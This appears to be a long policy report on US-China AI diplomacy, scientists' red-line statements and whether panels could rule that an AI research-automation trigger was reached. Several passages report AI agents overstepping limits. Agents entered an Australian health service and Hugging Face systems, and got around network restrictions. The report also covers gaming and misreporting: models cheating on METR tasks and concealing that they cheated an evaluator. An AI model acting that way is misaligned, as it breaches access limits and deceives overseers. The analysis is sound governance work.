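The US and Chinese versions are similar except for the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text kept the usual term. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The mismatch does little harm in the name of a dialogue, but in a trigger condition it could cause a dispute about which systems the agreement covers.

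The governments placed the dialogue within the trade consultations, which gave it two senior leaders who already meet regularly. But Bessent and He do not command armed forces or run AI laboratories. The arrangement also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Trump quickly limited expectations. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, when asked about sharing with China, said "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

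### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of what the dialogue would do. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But according to EconoTimes, China had not listed these subjects in its public summary.

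Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
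- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Taken literally, the wording about "any" decision would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, but the wording about launching an operation might require only that a general approve an attack, after which drones could choose their own targets for days. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, raises the same question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the whole operation. Bessent was answering questions in an interview, so his exact words may not reflect what the presidents agreed.

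VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that neither side included the understanding in any written statement after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. The Chinese account is consistent with Bessent's, but Beijing could later deny agreeing to a rule on military operations without contradicting anything it had published.

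An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. But the minister had given a definite answer to a definite Danish request. Bessent told an interviewer what should happen, and the Chinese government did not confirm his wording, so his remark is very weak evidence that either country meant to take on a legal duty.

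### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place, and no confirmed result has emerged. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that they had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and had prepared its agenda online and in person. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the meeting as due that month.

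A private meeting could still have been useful, because officials may speak more openly about testing and accidents when they do not have to announce anything. But outsiders cannot confirm that the dialogue produced agreed definitions or procedures until at least one government publishes them.

### Wider promises, weaker records

| Date | What the two sides discussed or promised | Public record |
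|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | both governments' accounts |
| May 2026 | a government dialogue on AI | a Chinese ministry statement and American officials' remarks |
| September 2026 | a dialogue and an incident channel | both governments' written statements |
| November 2026 | human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's interview |

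The scope has widened from nuclear weapons to military operations in general and to incidents that may not involve armed forces. But the broadest military promise is the least well documented. Biden's narrower promise on nuclear launch decisions appears in both governments' accounts, so an official in either country can at least quote it to the other.

The dialogue and the channel are the clearest advance. No new body came out of Lima, but officials can use the dialogue to prepare proposals between summits. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting also mentions an "action plan" for relations between the two countries and includes a pledge of more cooperation on AI. It is unknown whether the plan will contain any obligations on AI.

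The wording has not become more precise in the same way. The Lima sentence named a particular decision and used a clear term, "nuclear weapons", while "major military action" has no agreed meaning. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Legal force has not increased either, since nothing in the published statements of 2026 suggests that the two governments intended to create legal duties.

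### Why the incident channel is not yet a trigger

The governments have not defined an incident, named the offices that will send and receive alerts through the incident channel, or agreed what the other side must do after receiving one. They would have to settle at least these three things before an alert could create any legal obligation. The 1963 US–Soviet hotline worked without a definition of an emergency because it was only meant to let leaders talk.

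Descriptions of the channel already differ. Both governments referred simply to "incidents" in September, Bessent later spoke of "serious" ones, and United Daily News describes a channel for major emergencies. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, and the company said it had no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The damage seems to have been small and China was not the victim, but the model had entered another organisation's computers on its own, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether the United States would have to tell China.

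In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one government might mistake a technical accident for an attack. For example, if AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American power company during a test, a prompt warning from Beijing could prevent retaliation. But if Chinese officials considered the event too minor to report, American officials might discover the intrusion themselves and interpret the silence as proof of hostile intent.

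Neither the United States nor China has announced an office to handle AI incidents, though they may have chosen them privately. Not having such offices could delay a warning. An engineer who discovers a problem at night has to tell someone in government, who must then know who in the other capital is awake and has the authority to act. The US and Soviet nuclear risk reduction centres, agreed in 1987, solved this problem by keeping a staffed office in Washington and another in Moscow.

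The duty to respond may be the hardest of the three to secure. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China declined, although the line was working. A deadline for an answer would not have forced the minister to take the call, but it would have made his refusal a clear breach, as Russia's silence was under the Vienna Document in 2022.

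Even a well-run incident channel would probably miss the event meant to trigger an AI agreement. If AI systems came to lead half of a laboratory's research, its managers would not consider that an incident and might announce it as a success. The two governments would also have to require reports of agreed measurements of research automation.

### What happened to the agreements on air and sea encounters

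The two countries have tried something similar before. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which requires regular meetings on safety at sea. It is a binding executive agreement but has no detailed rules on how ships and aircraft should behave.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days after they landed on Hainan island. American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials with any authority. The 1998 agreement had created a forum for discussing accidents, which the two sides used later in 2001, but it had not created an emergency channel.

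The United States and China added rules of behaviour in a non-binding memorandum in November 2014 and extended them to encounters between military aircraft in 2015. The rules say that ships should avoid simulated attacks and that pilots should keep a safe distance, use agreed radio procedures and refrain from rude gestures. Like the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, the memorandum does not set a minimum distance between aircraft.

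| | 1998 agreement | 2014 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | binding | non-binding |
| Main content | regular consultations | rules for ships and, from 2015, aircraft |
| Definition of unsafe conduct | none | general rules, without fixed distances |
| Outside arbiter | none | none |

The governments made the rules more detailed but not legally binding. The memorandum also did not prevent dangerous flying. American officials counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of US aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The number fell after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, which suggests that relations between the leaders affected pilots' behaviour more than the memorandum did. However, the figures come only from the US, and China blames American surveillance flights near its coast for the encounters.

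Legal force did not stop China from cancelling the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024, so they were suspended during the years when American officials were recording the most dangerous encounters. China could also suspend the AI dialogue, which would be even easier because it is non-binding.

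Still, the arrangements have lasted. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, reviewed how both sides had followed the rules that year and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI dialogue could copy this yearly review, because it makes each military answer for particular encounters.

The countries are also still trying to improve their military communications. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises. It was unfinished by early December, and differing views within the US administration had slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If the two militaries need months to agree on crisis communications even after decades of practice, rules for a new technology will probably take longer.

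### Two ways to read the record

The case for gradual progress is stronger than it was a year ago, because the two governments have moved from one sentence about nuclear weapons to a recurring dialogue led by senior officials. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that working-level talks and crisis mechanisms could make stability between the countries "more durable". Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. Such exchanges could produce common tests that an arbiter might later use.

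Progress has been slow, though. The Geneva summit of 1985 led to a binding US–Soviet agreement on risk reduction centres within 22 months, whereas two years after Lima the United States and China had a channel without published procedures. The United States and the Soviet Union had a narrower task and had already accepted many nuclear agreements, so the subject may explain part of the delay.

A more sceptical reader would see the meetings as a way for both presidents to announce cooperation while avoiding limits. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. After the Shenzhen summit, he also said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). These statements are compatible, because a president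 who rejects global rules might still accept a deal with one rival. But if he judges rules by their cost to American companies, he is unlikely to consider a pause in training the most capable models moderate.

There is little evidence that the bilateral statements have displaced a treaty between the two countries, since neither was preparing one on AI research automation. The Shenzhen understanding can hardly have caused US opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons, which began years earlier. Its timing is more suspicious in that case, though, because Bessent announced it a day before the Geneva conference on those weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

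The competition over chips is a larger obstacle than the wording of any statement. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China objected and threatened countermeasures. Bessent said that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and he may be right, because both governments want to avoid an accidental war. A limit on AI training is different, because if American officials believe that chip controls will preserve their lead, they have less reason to accept a limit on their own laboratories. Chinese officials would hesitate to show inspectors where their computing power is, because Washington could use that information to tighten its controls.

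## What have scientists' joint statements on AI limits contributed?

Chinese and Western computer scientists have issued joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI since October 2023. In March 2024 they proposed a ban on AI systems that can improve themselves without human help. This proposal is closer to a research-automation trigger than anything the American and Chinese governments have published. Officials have met the scientists and sometimes used similar words, but there is little evidence that any government changed its policy because of the statements.

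### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Russell is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang is at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far.

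| Meeting | What the signatories wanted | Closest part to a triggered agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | registration of powerful models, independent audits, more safety research | red lines that would require a system's shutdown |
| Beijing, March 2024 | five red lines and the means to enforce them | the red line on systems that copy or improve themselves |
| Venice, September 2024 | emergency preparedness agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification | national safety authorities that agree on plans in advance |
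| Shanghai, July 2025 | safety checks before and after release, "Global Verifiable Red Lines" | an international body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | cyber capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release |

Some signatories are not scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, as a signatory in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. An OECD official signed at Ditchley, an official of Singapore's technology regulator signed in Venice, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai. These people know how governments and laboratories work, but their signatures did not commit any government or laboratory to act.

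In their Venice statement, the scientists proposed practical measures as a first step toward further agreement. National safety authorities would start by agreeing on measures such as model registration and disclosures, and experts would keep updating the list of accepted methods for checking them. The statement, printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, adds that states "will need to go further" in the long run.

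The London statement contains more elements of a triggered agreement than the other four statements. The English text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) calls for governments and developers to set the cyber thresholds together and put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". But the compact would only delay a model's release, so a laboratory could keep using the model internally to build its successor. The scientists mentioned loss of control only in a closing warning. Their proposals have become more precise about cyberattacks since 2024, but not about research automation.

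### The red line on self-improvement

The first of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is "Autonomous Replication or Improvement". The scientists wrote in Beijing that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless it has both "explicit human approval" and human "assistance". The rule covers both making "exact copies of itself" and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The second matters most for research automation, because laboratories usually make progress by training new models.

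Before anyone could hold a state to this rule, governments would have to settle what most of its words mean.

| Wording | What governments would have to define |
|---|---|
| "be able to" | which test shows the ability, and how often a system must pass it |
| "improve itself" | how large an improvement counts, and whether writing some of a successor's code is enough |
| "explicit human approval" | who approves, and whether one approval can cover months of work |
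| "assistance" | how much of the work people must still do |
| "similar or greater abilities" | which abilities to compare, and on which tests |

Suppose a laboratory's managers approve a six-month programme in which AI systems choose, run and judge every experiment, and the result is a better model. The systems have crossed the red line because the managers approved the work but did not assist with it. But if an engineer restarted a crashed server twice during those months, the laboratory could claim human assistance. A usable trigger condition would need a measure such as the share of research tasks that people still perform.

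Restatements of the rule can easily omit the word "assistance". Campaigners for a later appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, credit a similar rule to Chinese and American scientists, but their version bans only systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". That wording would allow the laboratory's six-month programme, since its managers had authorised it. The Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024 also refers only to approval.

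The Beijing statement also leaves out most of the mechanisms a triggered agreement needs. Its signatories wanted an international audit to judge whether each country's rules met global standards, with access to world markets depending on the result. The audit would serve as a partial arbiter and the loss of market access as a penalty, but the statement does not specify what a laboratory must do when a system crosses a line. It places the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their systems will not cross one. That standard is demanding because a single successful test can prove that a model has an ability, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. The signatories knew the lines were unfinished and called for methods to make them testable before systems came close to crossing them.

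### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched a broader appeal. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 90 organisations and 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

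The Global Call does not name any red lines. Its organisers could not agree on wording even among themselves, and they left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This made the appeal easier to sign. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, supports it, and the company's chief executive had already signed the Beijing statement. However, the company missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

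The English text of *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* calls for "an international agreement", while the French text calls for an "accord politique international", which a political declaration could satisfy. For the end of 2026, the organisers planned either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching treaty talks. They wanted the treaty to contain a list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. They also cite the Seoul commitments and the US–China statement on nuclear launch decisions as foundations, so campaigners are at least using those declarations to demand something stronger.

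Governments had not reached the agreement the campaign sought by early December 2026. The organisers' fundraising plan on Manifund, a funding website, aimed for a General Assembly resolution on red lines that September. Instead, about twenty leaders asked the UN to consider a new institution. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that on 24 November, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, the UN chief called for safeguards within a year, or by late 2027. Work on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, advanced in 2026, but in talks that began more than a decade before the campaign.

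One reason for the slow progress is that many governments had a different priority. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The campaign's organisers report that the same six dangers came up at each of their workshops, but people who attend a workshop on red lines are more likely than most officials to want red lines.

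### The letter from AI company employees

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

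The signatories wanted governments to have the option of slowing down later, not an immediate pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A triggered agreement has the same purpose, but the signatories did not propose a threshold or an arbiter. People who disagree about when to slow down could therefore all sign.

The employees explained that no company or country wants to slow down alone. John Schulman, another signatory and a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the letter would help create "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A researcher at one company may privately favour a joint limit but assume that rivals would reject it. Once more than a thousand people at competing companies have signed publicly, each can see that the others might accept a limit, and each knows that the others can see it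 too. Common knowledge among American companies does not extend to Chinese ones, though. The employees could also speak about the pace of internal research with more authority than outside scientists.

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably to the employees' letter, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Other events also influenced them. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was already discussing a slower pace. The US government has not taken up the request in the form the employees made it. Neither country's account of the US–China AI dialogue mentions tools for pacing research.

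### Did governments use the scientists' ideas?

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, credits unofficial dialogues, including those at Ditchley and Beijing, with informing later official negotiations. The Seoul ministers' statement, issued ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, is the best candidate for an official text that borrowed the scientists' wording. Both it and the Beijing statement warn about AI systems that replicate without "explicit human approval". However, researchers who test models were already using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, so the ministers' officials could have taken the idea from them.

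There is better evidence that scientists have presented their statements to officials than that governments have borrowed from them. The day after the scientists agreed on their red lines in Beijing, they presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account is from FAR.AI, a research group whose chief executive signed the statement. China later did not join the Seoul ministers' text, although that text covered some of the same dangers.

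Chinese officials had also used similar language before the dialogues began. In July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, China's UN ambassador called for humanity to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American research institute that favours strict limits on AI, quotes the remark in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

Zheng Nanning, a Chinese computer scientist, may have had more influence than the joint statements. He briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in July he warned publicly that AI systems able to improve themselves repeatedly could escape human control. He did not sign the Shanghai statement that week, and it is not known whether he had given the Politburo the same warning. Xi Jinping later mentioned the risk of losing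 control of AI in a public speech, apparently for the first time. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, cautions that the party may understand "human control" more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

World leaders acknowledged scientists most clearly in their call of September 2026. They cited warnings from scientists and technology executives that AI could advance faster than society can manage, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The warnings had been available for years, so the summer's incidents probably explain the timing of the call better, but the warnings may have helped the leaders decide what to ask for.

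### Pugwash and the test ban

In Beijing, the scientists credited "international scientific and governmental coordination" with helping to avert nuclear war. The usual example is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately from 1957. Supporters of the conferences often link them to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

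The main dispute was about underground tests, because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a distant seismometer. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union regarded inspection as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes". These would record tremors on Soviet territory without foreign staff, and an international body would collect and read the instruments.

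In December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. This is much better evidence of influence than anything in the record on AI, because within four months of scientists making a specific proposal, a leader had put it into a negotiating offer. But Washington wanted eight to ten inspections, later seven, and the talks stalled. Informal contacts had made things worse, because Khrushchev believed American representatives had privately indicated that about three would be enough.

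The treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, so it requires no sealed stations or inspections. The United States and Britain had offered a similar limited ban in August 1962, but Moscow had refused it. Most of the text was therefore available before the Cuban missile crisis that October, and the leaders became more willing to sign afterwards. The crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, Kennedy made a conciliatory speech in June 1963, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with the West.

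Historians disagree about how much credit scientists deserve for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studied Soviet archives and memoirs, argues that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists influenced Soviet policy on testing. Most accounts give more weight to Kennedy, Khrushchev and the Cuban missile crisis. Scientists also had influence through public opinion. Linus Pauling, an American chemist, collected about 11,000 scientists' signatures against testing in 1958, and research on radioactive fallout made atmospheric tests unpopular. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests provides for a worldwide network of seismic stations, but it has not entered into force.

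### Can a statement become an excuse to wait?

Scientists cannot bind a state, and a government could praise their work to put off its own. But a minister would struggle to present a scientists' statement as a substitute for a treaty, because the signatories are publicly asking for more. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, and argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) also reports that days earlier the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had called the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI, relying on a binding law rather than a scientists' statement.

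Governments can use calls for more research as an excuse to delay an agreement. In 1958 government experts agreed that a network of seismic stations could monitor a nuclear test ban. Within months, new American data suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to detect than the experts had thought, and opponents of a complete ban used this to argue against it. An undefined red line on AI self-improvement would give governments a similar reason to delay. Chinese and American scientists could weaken that excuse by publishing a joint test of how much AI research a system can do without human help. They could try the test on existing models before either government accepts a limit.

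## Could scientific panels decide that an AI trigger has been reached?

Even if scientists agreed on a test of AI research automation, someone would have to run it on the newest models and announce the result. Governments have set up three bodies that might eventually take on this role: the International AI Safety Report, a scientific panel at the United Nations, and a network of AI safety institutes. None of them could do it today. The UN panel can publish findings but has no right to test models, and the institutes test models only with the companies' permission. In older treaties, scientists have usually supplied the evidence and governments have decided how to respond.

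### What the three AI bodies can do

| Body | Mandate | Who appoints it | Access to unreleased models | Findings about a named system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | review research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Britain chose the chair; about 30 governments nominated advisers | none of its own | describes published tests but gives no verdicts |
| UN scientific panel | review existing research every year, with extra briefs | the General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | none of its own | yes, in one brief so far |
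| Network of AI safety institutes | develop common ways of testing models | each government runs its own institute | some institutes, by agreement with companies | individual institutes publish some results |

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley. After an interim edition, titled the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The writers review published research, so they can discuss an unreleased model only if its developer or an outside tester has published something about it. They add short updates between editions, but such a review is too slow to start a 30-day deadline.

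The General Assembly gave the UN panel a formal mandate in *A/RES/79/325* (2025) to analyse "existing research" in one "non-prescriptive" report a year and to add thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. UN News (2026) calls its role "scientific rather than regulatory". According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members. They serve for three years. Two are American and two are Chinese, but all serve in a personal capacity.

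The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued a preliminary report on AI in general in July. Its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is more relevant to a trigger because it contains findings about one company's systems. The panel found that OpenAI's agents had got around limits on their network access, broken into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, and tried to conceal that they had cheated an evaluator. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. An arbiter would need definitions like this, but with a numerical threshold for "reliably".

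The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR. Its brief came out about two months after the breach became public and made no recommendations. The case was also unusually easy to discover, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it. If a laboratory automated half of its research, there would be no victim to report it.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the panel for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and for publishing no declarations of its members' interests. They add that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but takes much of its evidence on capabilities from developers. They do not claim that anyone has captured the panel. Better disclosure could fix these faults in an annual review. A panel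 that decided whether a trigger had been reached would have a more serious problem if it relied on developers' evidence, because the developers would know at which figure they would have to stop work.

The safety institutes have better access to AI models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. But the companies had agreed to this voluntarily and could limit what the institutes saw. The institutes' international network ran its first joint exercise in November 2024 on a Meta model that anyone could download, so it needed no special permission. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. An arbiter would need the kind of work the new name describes, but China has never been a member of the network.

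Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes turning the network of institutes into an international AI agency in stages. The institutes would first run evaluations together, then develop safeguards through the AI summits, later monitor whether countries were following them, and finally try out inspections of data centres. Countries that stayed outside would lose access to advanced chips. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades. The summits have since moved away from the subject.

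*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the text of the leaders' September appeal to the UN, does not specify who would determine whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

### How three treaties use scientists

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. At least every four years its parties review the limits, with advice from panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. Only the parties can change a limit. If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. The change binds every party six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. In 1990, after the panels' first assessments, the parties replaced a planned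 50% cut in the main ozone-depleting gases with a complete phase-out.

Ozone scientists can also sample the air without anybody's permission. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. But outsiders have no comparable way to detect that AI systems are running a laboratory's experiments.

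Disarmament negotiators in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, eighteen years before they opened formal negotiations on the 1996 nuclear test ban. Its members worked out how countries could share seismic recordings to detect underground explosions, and they tested the system in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. The treaty's negotiators therefore had a working prototype. The group's work is good evidence that a technical group can help a later treaty without any legal force, although it did not persuade governments to start negotiating.

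The test-ban treaty does not let scientists declare a violation. Its data centre in Vienna sends states recordings and analyses, and each state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Once the treaty is in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve any on-site inspection.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows how a scientific finding can come to have consequences. When its inspectors began investigating attacks in Syria in 2014, they could report whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who had used them. A joint OPCW-UN team could name those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the team's renewal in the Security Council.

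In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify attackers. In its first report under that mandate, in April 2020, an OPCW team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks. That finding led the members to vote 87 to 15 a year later to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation, a mild penalty.

The OPCW's members gave the inspectors explicit power to name a culprit, and they could act on the finding by a majority vote that Russia could not veto. These rules made the difference, not better science, since the joint team had also produced strong evidence and still lost its mandate. The Montreal Protocol has a similar voting rule. Even if an AI panel published excellent reports, governments would still need to agree beforehand on what would follow from a finding.

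### Would GPT-5.6 Sol have met a 40-hour trigger?

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose two governments agreed to halt large training runs once any model reached a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week.

In June 2026 METR published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ because METR used different ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it passed a task without doing it as intended. Only the two higher figures would trigger the halt under the agreement.

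In a hypothetical example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three.

| How the scorer treats cheating | Success rate | Has it reached 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| as failure | 4 of 10, or 40% | no |
| leave those attempts out | 4 of 7, or 57% | yes |
| as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | yes |

It is reasonable to count cheating as failure, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the research. But the model might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had been closed, so this rule could understate its ability. Under an agreement about loss of control, skilful cheating might even count as a warning in itself. Governments would have to choose a scoring rule before they knew which country's model it would affect.

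METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It had already said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An arbiter that relied on METR's test might have refused to make a finding, and the two governments would need a rule for that outcome. If the agreement stayed dormant whenever the test was inconclusive, models could become too capable for the test to measure without the limits ever taking effect.

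A long time horizon is also only indirect evidence of research automation. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that passes a test for a dangerous capability is not necessarily dangerous, though one that fails is probably safe in that respect. Righetti recommends designing tests that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. An equivalent trial for research automation might give an AI system to some research teams but not to similar teams, then compare their progress. This would measure the effect directly, though it could take months.

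### Does AI lead a quarter of the research?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. If a trigger required AI to lead 25% of a laboratory's research, Anthropic would have exceeded it by one percentage point.

But Anthropic defined "leads", held the records and used its own models to rate the work. A slightly stricter outside rater might have reached 24%. Anthropic probably didn't understate the figure to avoid a pause, because no pause depended on it. If a pause did depend on it, the company would have a reason to prefer the stricter rating.

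An arbiter could audit the figure by checking a random sample of tasks. If AI led 26% of 400 sampled tasks, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, too wide to tell 26% from 25%. Reducing the margin to one point would require about 7,400 tasks. Its auditors would also have to read confidential research records, which a laboratory would be reluctant to show to inspectors from a rival country.

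How the auditors count the work could matter more than sampling error. Suppose AI leads 26 of a laboratory's 100 tasks, and each of those takes one day while each of the other 74 takes four. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the working time. Measuring the share of code written by AI could give a much higher figure. Anthropic said in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, so by that measure an agreement with a 25% threshold would already have been active for months.

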